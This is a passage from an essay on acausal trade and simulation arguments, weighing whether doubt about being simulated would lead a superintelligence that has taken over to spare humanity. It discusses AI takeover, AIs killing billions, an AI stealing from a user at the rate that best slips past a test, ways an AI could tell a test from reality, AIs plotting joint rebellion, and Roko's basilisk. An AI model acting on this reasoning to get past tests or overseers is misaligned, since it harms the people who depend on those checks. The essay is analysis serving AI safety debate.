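Alexander combines these ideas and imagines the superintelligences of all universes agreeing to replace their separate values with a shared average. Reasoning from counterfactual mugging, they count the weak generously, so the pact maximises the total utility of everyone willing to join. He identifies this with the moral law, at least as utilitarians understand it. The merged mind would care about mortals partly because some members inherited kind values from their creators, and partly because mortals might one day build a new member. Mortals who did its will could also count as provisional members, and it could reward them after death.

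The argument goes wrong when it extends the handshake to separate universes. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs merge because each could otherwise lose a war, but superintelligences in different universes can't fight. Each already controls everything it can reach, so it gains from merging only if it cares about what happens elsewhere. A superintelligence that wanted only to catalogue the beetles in its own universe would have no reason to join.

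Counterfactual mugging doesn't fill this gap. A superintelligence that already knows it is strong would have to honour a bargain that it never made and that would have helped it if it had been weak. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should do this, but Alexander's argument works only if every superintelligence agrees with them.

He also changes who benefits. The pact serves everyone willing to join, but he equates it with a moral law that covers everyone, including those who can't join a pact, such as babies, animals and most of the dead.

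The multiverse helps with one of Tipler's difficulties, which is that successors who emulated every possible human would emulate many who never lived. If every possible universe exists, all of those people lived somewhere. But every possible host then exists too, including those who would copy the dying to torment them, so the hope of an afterlife depends on whether kind hosts run more copies than cruel ones.

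### Oesterheld's compromise

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues for cooperation between universes that doesn't depend on mergers or simulations. He starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike must each choose, without communicating, whether to give every other player $2 or keep $5. Each player does better by keeping the $5, whatever the others do. But if all twenty keep it, each ends up with $5, compared with $38 if they all give. Hofstadter thought that players who know they reason alike should give, because whatever one of them concludes, the others will too. When he tried a game of this kind on his friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated.

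Oesterheld thinks agents across a large universe are in the same position. An agent who wants to reduce suffering may live where little suffering remains, while an agent elsewhere who values art may live in a world full of both art and suffering. Each could do more for the other's values than for its own. He concludes that all such agents should pursue the same compromise, an impartially weighted sum of everyone's values.

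This conclusion does not establish what those values are, so Oesterheld looks for evidence about them. He cites research by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people how various changes would affect society in 2050. People supported policies mainly when they expected the policies to make society more caring and moral. If distant agents have similar preferences, the compromise will favour kindness. This is better evidence than Tipler or Alexander offers, but it comes from a single species, and Oesterheld accepts that most of the agents cooperating in this way might be artificial intelligences or emulations.

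Oesterheld compares an agent who adopts the compromise to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who acts like a devout Catholic because her society punishes people who don't. He doesn't claim that the compromise would make anyone care about others for their own sake.

The idea has had a small following. The *Overview*, a list of research kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes work from as recently as 2025 but says the subject is not currently a priority for the centre.

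### Critch's acausal norms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal Normalcy* (2023) that bargaining with one stranger at a time is inefficient, and that a civilisation would do better to work out which norms nearly all civilisations could accept and follow those. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for a long time. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's home or a country's border. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. People often break such norms, and Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

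He argues that civilisations could agree on a norm through reasoning alone, and supports this with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and let ☐*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Suppose the civilisations will follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. In symbols, ☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x*. It follows that they will all follow the norm:

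1. If *x* is true, then "☐*x* → *x*" is true, because an if-then statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So if there is a proof of *x*, there is also a proof of "☐*x* → *x*".
3. By our supposition, such a proof leads everyone to follow the norm. So if there is a proof of *x*, then *x* is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of "☐*x* → *x*".
5. By our supposition again, everyone follows the norm.

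The proof is valid, and it avoids the regress of simulations. But it works for any norm. If civilisations were willing to torment emulations on the same condition, the same proof would show that they all torment them. Critch therefore has to rely on his separate claim that respect for boundaries is widely appealing.

Even that norm might not help predecessors. It could protect an emulation's mind from interference, but also a host's computers from neighbours who want to rescue the emulations inside. It might also forbid resurrection, since the dead can't consent.

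### What the powerless can offer

The dead have nothing to trade. Oesterheld illustrates the general problem with a millionaire who has $1 million and a beggar who has $10, and who want different things. If they pool their money and divide it equally between their two sets of wishes, the millionaire's wishes get $500,005, about half of what she could have spent alone, so she has no reason to agree. Oesterheld suggests that the gains from a compromise should probably be proportional to the resources each set of values brings to it. On that rule, the dead would receive nothing in their own right.

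He has a more promising argument for helping the weak, based on a game he calls the donation ladder. Players stand in a long line, and each can give $5 to the next player or keep $2. Nobody can repay the player who helped them, and nobody knows their own place in the line. If they all think alike, a player who gives has good evidence that the player before her is giving too, so she can expect $5 if she gives and only $2 if she doesn't. Similarly, a civilisation that discovers a much weaker one should treat it well, because doing so is evidence that civilisations stronger than itself will do the same for it.

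This works only while the players don't know their places in line. If they do, the first player, with nobody behind her, keeps her $2, and cooperation unravels. The same would happen among nested simulations if everyone knew which level was the basement. Oesterheld thinks the players could still cooperate if they had committed themselves before learning their places. If a collective mind were sure that nothing stood above it, it would be in the first player's position and would have a reason to be kind only if it had made such a commitment.

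Oesterheld also recognises that an agent gains nothing by helping those who don't reason in this way, because excluding them gives no other cooperator a reason to exclude the agent. That leaves out animals, young children and committed causal decision theorists such as Lewis. It also leaves out almost everyone who has ever died, since few of them can have considered the question. Oesterheld says he cares about such people anyway, out of altruism rather than because of the argument.

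The dead could still benefit indirectly if some powerful civilisation cared about them. That civilisation could produce beetle catalogues for a distant cataloguer, who in return would resurrect the dead in the cataloguer's own universe. Acausal trade could therefore lead to kind treatment in places where nobody is kind, but only if someone with resources elsewhere is kind.

### Many possible bargains

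The cataloguer and the composer don't have to trade on equal terms. The composer might spend only a third of its resources on beetles, and the cataloguer would still be better off than without a trade. Since they can't negotiate, each must guess which bargain the other has in mind.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a version of the folk theorem for this situation. Any outcome that improves on everyone pursuing only their own goals can be an equilibrium, in the sense that each agent chooses what is best given what its choice implies about the others. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar theorem for programs that simulate one another, provided they share a source of random numbers. Without one, they can't reach every outcome, and civilisations that have never been in contact would have no obvious source to share.

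Treutlein suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. They should therefore choose gains of 4 and 4 over gains of 6 and 2, because 16 is more than 12. But to calculate gains, they need to know what would have happened without a bargain. Each might have pursued its own goals, or each might have done whatever most improved its bargaining position, including damaging what the other values. Treutlein finds that bargains based on the second assumption can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

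Some members may also do better by forming a smaller group. This counts against Alexander's single pact, because strong civilisations might prefer to leave the weak ones out. Treutlein shows that a smaller group can do better even with the Nash solution, though he also shows that under certain assumptions some other stable bargain always exists.

### How much one choice reveals about a stranger's

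Oesterheld's condition for cooperating has the same form as the one for building afterlives for simulated people. Suppose an agent can give another a benefit *b* or take a smaller benefit *s* for itself. An evidential decision theorist should give when *rb* > *s*, where *r* is again the amount by which its choice raises the chance that the other will cooperate. In the trade between the cataloguer and the composer, *b* is 10 and *s* is 1, so each should cooperate only if doing so raises the chance that the other will cooperate by more than 10 percentage points.

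The decisions of such different minds may be only weakly correlated, if at all. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different values can still use the same decision theory, and that huge numbers can make up for weak correlations. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

However, a universe large enough to contain a billion such strangers would also contain many near-copies of the agent, whose choices would match its own much more closely. Treutlein's model includes the losses to an agent's values when others who share those values also compromise. Suppose there are a million near-copies who always choose as the agent does, and a million strangers who are each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if the agent does. Suppose also that, by the agent's values, each near-copy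 who cooperates means a loss of one unit and each stranger who cooperates means a gain of ten. If the agent cooperates, the loss through the near-copies is a million units, while the gain from the extra 10,000 cooperating strangers is only 100,000. Making the universe a thousand times larger would multiply both figures by a thousand. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the strangers greatly outnumber the near-copies, in this case by more than ten to one.

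The gains also shrink when each side thinks the other is rare. In one of Treutlein's models, the value of spending resources on a goal grows with the square root of the amount spent. Let *p* be the proportion of other civilisations that each side believes to be of the other kind. The best symmetrical bargain then raises each side's expected utility by a factor of √(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))²), which gives these results:

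| Value of *p* | Share of resources each side spends on the other's goal | Gain from trading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

When *p* is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein argues that *p* can also account for doubts about whether the others are similar enough to cooperate, which would lower it further. The gain shrinks more slowly if the value of resources levels off faster, as it does when value is logarithmic in resources.

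Even 0.01 per cent of a universe's resources might be more than enough to resurrect everyone who ever lived on Earth, but cruel civilisations could also obtain a share that size by bargaining.

### Threats and Roko's basilisk

If acausal trade can reward people, it might also be able to punish them. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. If they had died, it could punish emulations of them. It would do this to motivate people who foresaw the punishment to help. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a look, because just thinking about it was supposed to put people at risk.

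The reasoning is the same as in Alexander's afterlife, where people do what a distant mind wants because they predict how it will treat them. There are several good reasons to doubt that such a threat would work:

- By the time the superintelligence exists, its creation is in the past. Punishing people would use resources and change nothing, so it would have no reason to go through with the threat unless it had somehow committed itself.
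- People can't predict a superintelligence well enough to know whether it would really punish them. If they would behave the same way whether or not it would, it gains nothing by punishing them.
- Someone who refuses to give in to such threats removes the reason for making them.
- Another possible superintelligence might punish people for helping the first one. Nobody has reason to obey one imagined mind rather than another.

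Critch has heard that worrying about acausal trade has harmed some people's mental health, and believes that none of its supposed dangers is credible when considered carefully.

Most of these objections apply equally to rewards. People can't check whether a distant mind would give them an afterlife, or know which of many possible minds to please. The third objection is different, because ignoring threats protects a person, whereas ignoring offers only loses them good bargains. Agents therefore have some reason to trade while ignoring extortion.

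The two aren't always easy to tell apart. Suppose a cruel civilisation would gain 5 from tormenting its emulations, and a distant kind one can offer it something worth 10 to stop. Both civilisations gain, and so do the emulations. But other civilisations might then start tormenting emulations, or adopt a policy of doing so, to get similar offers. The kind civilisation would have to make offers only to those that would have been cruel anyway, and it would need to understand them extremely well to identify them.

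### When one player can simulate the other

A powerful agent can often simulate a weaker one that cannot simulate it back. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In their main example, Alice must decide whether to trust a company's AI with her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and she loses her savings. Alice expects the AI to defect, so she keeps her money.

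Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. In the better of two kinds of equilibrium, she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the company tells it to defect 7 per cent of the time. If the company defected more often, Alice would always simulate the AI, and if it never defected, she would stop paying for simulations. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. But the other kind of equilibrium remains possible, in which she expects betrayal and keeps her money.

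Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in one player is the only obstacle to cooperation, letting the other player simulate them makes possible an equilibrium that both prefer, provided the simulation takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can hurt one or both players. For example, two people could run a successful business together and keep one partner's share in a password-protected account. If the other can simulate her choosing the password, he can steal the money, so she won't go into business with him.

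Emulations can draw little reassurance from these results. Simulation helps Alice because she is the one who could be betrayed. When a host simulates a person, the host is already safe, and the person needs to know whether the host can be trusted. The researchers also assume that the simulating player always chooses the response that suits it best, which rules out empty threats and unrewarded kindness.

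The method could protect weaker beings if they were able to test a powerful agent before giving it control. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI that can invest a user's money, which is worth 1 to the AI, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the AI once in a simulation that it can't tell from reality, and gives it the money only if it doesn't steal there. If the AI steals with probability *p* whenever it faces the choice, it passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and then gets 1 + 2*p* on average. Its expected utility is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*), which is highest when *p* is 1/4.

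The AI's best policy is therefore to steal a quarter of the time. It will fail the test in 25 per cent of cases, pass and then invest honestly in about 56 per cent, and pass and then steal in about 19 per cent. Its uncertainty makes it behave much better than it otherwise would, even though it does not care about the user. But it has this reason to behave only because the user can still refuse to hand over the money. Kovařík and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more capable, it may also become harder to stop them telling a simulation from the real world.

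## Whether doubt about being simulated would make a powerful successor spare the weak

People who have lost control of a superintelligence can't refuse it anything, unlike a user who tests an AI in a simulation and can still refuse to hand over the money. Some writers hope that the superintelligence would spare them anyway, because it couldn't rule out that its victory was simulated and that a host was watching to see how it treated its makers.

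The usual example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that simulations could restrain such an AI, and Bostrom later called the idea "anthropic capture". The most detailed defence is Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a reply to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued in 2022 that decision theory gives us no reason to expect mercy.

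### Soares's case against expecting mercy

Soares writes about agents that treat a prediction of their choice as depending on the choice itself. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a partner who reasons as it does. Soares argues that it cooperates only when it gets more by doing so. It takes both boxes if the predictor fills the closed box whatever the agent does, and it defects if its partner is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He therefore disagrees with some people's inference that such an agent would be friendly enough to leave us a few stars.

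Humans are like the rock unless their own conduct depends on what the AI will do. Suppose we keep a paperclip-making AI locked up and offer to release it in return for half the universe. We study its code, guess that it is 50 per cent likely to keep its word, and decide that a quarter of the universe on average is good enough. We would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same to us, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips. Honesty benefits the AI only if we can tell honest AIs from treacherous ones. Soares thinks that anyone who understood minds that well could build a benevolent AI instead.

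*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that an AI would not spare us just because it would lose little by doing so. He calculates that leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would not send. The comparison works for an AI that gets nothing in return, but leaves open whether someone might offer it something for sparing Earth.

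Soares considers several ways simulations could reward or penalise the AI. One is for humans to train it in ever more elaborate simulations, so that it never knows when it has reached the real world. He thinks it would know, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation we could run. The AI could test for this by looking for answers that are easy to check but very hard to find, such as the factors of an enormous number.

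Humans could also ask for half the universe and promise to use it to simulate and reward the AI. If the reward were 1 per cent of the universe, the AI would get 51 per cent by accepting but 100 per cent by taking everything. Threatening simulated copies would work no better, in his view, because an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them. He also sees no reason why unknown hosts would reward kindness to humans. They might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for something arbitrary such as making corkscrews.

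### Mercy in exchange for planets

Matolcsi accepts most of this but proposes that someone else would reward the AI. In some possible futures, humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and their descendants control a large part of the universe. These descendants could simulate many worlds like ours, let an AI take over in each, and watch how it behaves.

To earn a reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building dangerous rivals, leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and change its own code so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. The hosts then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people instead, it can expect at most a computer to run on. An AI in basement reality that makes the change gives up one planet and can still take the rest of the universe.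 Even if it later becomes certain that it has no host, the commitment will already be part of its code.

Let *q* be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth gains the AI ten planets if it is in one and loses it one planet if it is not. Sparing the Earth is therefore worthwhile when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). If *q* is 50 per cent, sparing the Earth gains the AI 4.5 planets on average.

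The hosts can raise *q* by running more simulations. Suppose humans keep control with probability *p*, and whenever they do, they run *N* simulations in which an AI takes over. The AI should then spare the Earth if 10*pN* > 1 − *p*. The hosts offer 10*N* planets in total, and the table shows how large this total must be for the AI to spare the Earth.

| Chance that humans keep control | Planets the hosts must offer in total | Simulations needed at ten planets each |
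|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 | 1 |
| 10% | More than 9 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 999 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | About a million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² | About 4 × 10²¹ |

The part of the universe we could eventually reach contains roughly 10²² stars. A million planets would therefore be a negligible share of its resources, while the figure in the last row would require several planets from every star.

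For an AI that cares only about how many planets it gets, one simulation with a prize of a million planets is as good as 100,000 with prizes of ten. Soares and others concluded that the simulations are unnecessary, and that the proposal is really acausal trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where they lose. Matolcsi agrees that the two are equivalent, but he would still run the simulations because the AI that takes over might be a causal decision theorist. Such an AI would ignore an acausal bargain, but if it may be inside the hosts' simulation, sparing humans could cause the hosts to reward it.

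The condition 10*pN* > 1 − *p* means that, averaged over winning and losing, the hosts give away more planets than they save, so someone who valued every planet equally would refuse the trade. Matolcsi would accept it because he values the survival of his friends and their children far above a few extra planets. The plan requires some hosts to feel this way.

### The cost of delay

An AI that spares us may lose much more than one planet, because its quickest route into space might be to cover the Earth with factories, making it uninhabitable. Sparing us could therefore delay the AI, and the expansion of the universe is constantly carrying galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of what we could reach. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one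 part in 100 million.

Let *F* be the total fraction of the universe that the hosts offer. To make up for a loss of one part in 100 million, they need *pF* > (1 − *p*)/10⁸. If *p* is 10 per cent, one part in 11 million is enough. If *p* is one in a million, they must offer about 1 per cent of the universe. If *p* is below one in 100 million, even the whole universe is not enough. The plan could therefore save humans who had a reasonable chance of controlling their AI, but not those whose chance was always negligible.

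It also offers little protection during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people killed, so an AI that killed one billion of eight billion people would lose 1.25 planets. An AI racing against rivals for the whole universe would accept that loss for even a slightly better chance of winning. Matolcsi repeats an estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions, and says that his plan is no substitute for preventing a takeover.

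### Who would be left to pay

Soares's main objection is that there may be too few winners. The two men discuss this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. We could give humans a 50 per cent chance of controlling their AI without believing that they succeed in half the branches, because we may not know whether the problem is easy enough for almost every branch to solve or so hard that almost none does. Soares suggests that where humans fail, they might have needed the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses to succeed. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵ would then win, as in the last row of the table.

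In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi replied that history is less rigid than this, since an important researcher might fall ill or a war might stop the production of computer chips. He and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, also argued that Soares couldn't consistently hold this view and think his own work on AI safety worthwhile. Quantum luck before Soares's birth could have produced a different child, so if his career makes any noticeable difference to our chances, that luck does too.

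Soares answered that he doesn't know which kind of world he is in, so he still has reason to try. He also agreed that the odds improve if the branches split further back. Over fifty years, chance can change who is born, and a different population might succeed.

But people in more distant branches have less reason to help us in particular. People whose history separated from ours last year would include near-copies of us and our families, but nearly all of them would lose too. People whose history separated from ours a century ago might include more winners, but those winners would have many other lost worlds to consider. Suppose people win in one branch in a billion and want to rescue all the rest. At one planet per branch, they need about a billion planets, which they can easily supply. If each rescue must make up for a year's delay, they need ten times the resources in the universe.

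Greenblatt suggested a larger insurance scheme that would include aliens. Civilisations that didn't yet know whether they could control their AI would adopt a policy of rescuing those that failed. The policy resembles Oesterheld's donation ladder, in which players give before they know their place in the line. Soares thought the scheme would require large contributions, because members would tend to fail for the same reasons.

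After a private discussion, he conceded part of the case. He had argued that distant hosts would waste resources on AIs that never existed, because they couldn't work out which ones had really taken over. He now accepted that hosts could wait for a nearby species to lose control of its AI, and then make that AI an offer. He also accepted that a worthwhile share of rescuers might be acting on such a bargain. But he still thought that much would depend on what the aliens who bargained for us wanted, and he expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

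### Whether the winners would honour the promise

Once humans have won, keeping the promise can no longer help them, just as paying can no longer help the person in counterfactual mugging who has already seen the coin. The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that nobody today can bind the winners to the promise. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures, which the child would ignore once grown.

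Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai doubted this, because people who want as much as possible of something may value their last planet as highly as their first. Matolcsi also feared that he himself would conclude, after a million safe years, that the trade wasn't worth making, and he wanted his present self to be able to object.

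A doubtful promise can still work if the offer is large enough. If the winners keep their promise with probability *k*, the AI should spare the Earth when 10*pkN* > 1 − *p*, so halving *k* doubles the offer they must make. Not everyone has to contribute. Matolcsi imagines dividing the universe equally among everyone now alive, which would give each person about one part in eight billion. Eighty people could then make up for a loss of one part in 100 million by giving up their entire shares. More people would be needed if humans had less than an even chance of winning.

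Another commenter, Buck, warned against promising anything so definite while the dangers of acausal trade remain unclear. Matolcsi settled for a weaker promise to support the plan and contribute to it if nobody finds a serious new objection.

### Whether the AI could tell that it was safe to kill

Soares's point about computing power applies to simulations that present-day humans might run, but Matolcsi's hosts have far greater resources. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could let life evolve on real planets under an artificial sky. They could also interfere with the AI's thoughts, for instance by making it underestimate how often humans win. Because such interference is possible, even an AI in basement reality would have reason to distrust its estimate.

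The rules also discourage the AI from investigating. Suppose it tests whether it is simulated before committing itself. In basement reality, it finds out and keeps the extra planet, but in a simulation, the hosts see the test and withhold the ten planets. Attacking at once has the same payoffs, so an AI with a *q* above 1/11 should commit itself without testing.

This reasoning fails if the AI already has evidence that no kind host would have created it. Matolcsi thinks hosts should create only beings that will end up glad to exist. An AI that was constantly miserable might therefore conclude that it was in basement reality and could safely kill everyone. This is Facal's argument from suffering, applied to an AI. Matolcsi would rather leave this gap in the plan than create miserable AIs to close it.

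The simulated humans create a similar difficulty, because conscious people would suffer in the takeovers. Matolcsi would prefer to use unconscious imitations or volunteers from the hosts' own world. If neither would convince the AI, he would give the victims an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had lived. The AI is harder to replace with an unconscious imitation, because if hosts simulated only unconscious AIs, a conscious one could infer that it was real.

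An AI might also ignore the argument. One commenter complained that people who find reasoning about simulations baffling assume a superintelligence will too. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might prefer the planet within its reach to a reward from simulators it has never met. He thinks such an AI would be less likely to manage a takeover, but notes that many shrewd politicians would never take a simulation argument seriously.

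### Rival hosts with other demands

"Two can play this game," wrote Lucius Bushnaq in reply to Matolcsi. An AI that had taken over the universe could also simulate its younger self and reward the copies that ignored humans. Suppose humans win 1 per cent of the time and run a million simulations, while the AI wins 99 per cent of the time and runs ten million. A young AI would then have about a one-in-1,000 chance of being in a simulation run by humans.

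How much this matters depends on what the AI wants. If it wants to survive, its older self can offer survival to the copies that attack, and with these numbers attacking is much better. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gains none by attacking, because its older self will fill the universe with paperclips whatever the copies do. Bushnaq doubted that a sensible AI would care how many simulations each side ran. He expected humans to get a share roughly in proportion to their chance of winning, which might keep them alive for a billion years or only one.

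A rival that actually rewarded destroying the Earth could cancel the incentive to spare it. Suppose human hosts exist in 10 per cent of branches and offer 20 planets for sparing the Earth, so their offer is worth 2 planets on average. Suppose also that an AI that wants staples controls another 30 per cent and offers 10 planets to any AI that turns the Earth into staples. That offer is worth 3 planets on average, so the paperclip-maker should accept it instead.

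However, the staple-maker would have no reason to make this offer. It would give up 3 planets on average and get at most one in return, and a staple on Earth is worth no more to it than a staple anywhere else. Human hosts can accept such a loss because the Earth matters more to them than other planets do. This is Matolcsi's best answer to the objection, and it works for rivals who are indifferent to us. But a host that hated humans, or enjoyed their suffering, could accept a similar loss to have us treated badly.

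Some demands may also be common because hosts reward the people they simulate for creating more hosts with the same goal. Such a goal could spread whether or not it includes kindness. An AI that took this possibility seriously might decide that its most likely hosts wanted help reproducing and did not care what happened to humans.

The commenter TsviBT questioned why the AI should think of human hosts at all. If it ought to spare us in case our descendants are watching, then perhaps we ought to be kinder to crows in case the descendants of crows are simulating us. Matolcsi answered that no crow ever feared losing the world to primates and planned to reward merciful ones. Some humans do fear losing it to AI, and he wrote his post largely to leave evidence that they would reward a merciful AI. Such evidence makes human hosts easier for an AI to predict than most others, but it can't establish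 how many other hosts there are.

### Karma tests and other proposals

None of these calculations give the AI a reason for mercy if it can prove that humans never win. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) tries to make the AI doubt even such a proof. The paper proposes that hosts simulate beings who believe they have absolute power, and edit their thoughts so that false mathematics seems true to them. In one example, a group of old women rule their world by magic, and whenever they reason about the universe, they conclude that magic has to exist. If they treat the weak kindly, the hosts reward them with resources in the real world. Otherwise, the hosts withhold the reward but don't punish them harshly, since the hosts may be being tested too.

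An AI that knew about these tests could never be completely certain that it had won. Under the proposal, it would devote only a billionth of the universe to kindness, which is still about ten trillion stars. The possible reward is so large that even a remote chance of it might seem worth giving up that share.

One commenter objects that a civilisation that had never feared its own AI would have no reason to run the tests. The proposal's author replies that any conflict in which one side feared total defeat could provide a reason. Matolcsi raises an objection that is harder to answer. He asks how the AI would know whom to be kind to, since its simulators might be crystal people who care only about rocks. The author answers that the AI should help every weaker agent, because the universe has room for them all. Matolcsi replies that there won't be enough room if "agent" is defined broadly enough,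 or if the AI must also help agents who don't yet exist. He adds that beings from a world with different logic might even enjoy torture, and that he has no idea how many would.

The tests also undermine the incentive they are meant to create, because an AI that can't trust its reasoning about who wins has the same reason to doubt its conclusions about what the hosts reward.

According to another recent proposal, cooperation is the AI's best choice whether or not it is simulated. Any careful civilisation would test a superintelligence many times before releasing it, so the AI should expect to be in a test, where misconduct would lead to termination. If it is not simulated, misconduct would lead to a war with humans. But fear of war restrains an AI only while humans can fight back, and then it has reason to be careful even if it is sure it isn't simulated. If humans can't fight back, the only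 remaining danger is that the AI is in a simulation whose host would terminate it for misconduct.

The same proposal has a better argument about groups of AIs. An AI that suggests a joint rebellion might be working for the host, just as a stranger who suggests a robbery might be an undercover police officer. This could make AIs reluctant to conspire while they are unsure. It gives them no reason to keep sparing people once they are sure, which is why Matolcsi wants the AI to change its code early.

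### Kindness that someone else pays for

In the condition for helping given earlier, α*b* + *R* > *c*, both α and the expected return *R* are normally zero when an indifferent successor deals with powerless predecessors. Matolcsi's hosts would supply *R* because they care about us, which means their own α towards us is high. If no host anywhere cared about us, the successor would get no reward and would not spare us. The paperclip-maker's α would stay at zero, so it would leave people alone but would not mind if they were miserable.

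Matolcsi hopes to get more from an AI with modest goals, such as its own survival. The hosts would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that cared about humans. They would give it a 50 per cent chance of survival if it merely spared the Earth, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed people needlessly. An AI with no altruistic motive would then have a reason to create an altruistic one. Greenblatt objected that other hosts could make equally tempting offers to an AI so easily moved by simulations, and Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan was less likely to work.

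Even this would help only people alive at the takeover. Soares mentions a possibility closer to resurrection, in which an AI might scan human brains before killing their owners and store the scans in case it ever met aliens who wanted to buy them. Kind aliens might then run the scans as emulations and give them somewhere to live. But the AI would sell to whoever offered the most paperclips, and it would have no scans of anyone who had died before it arrived.
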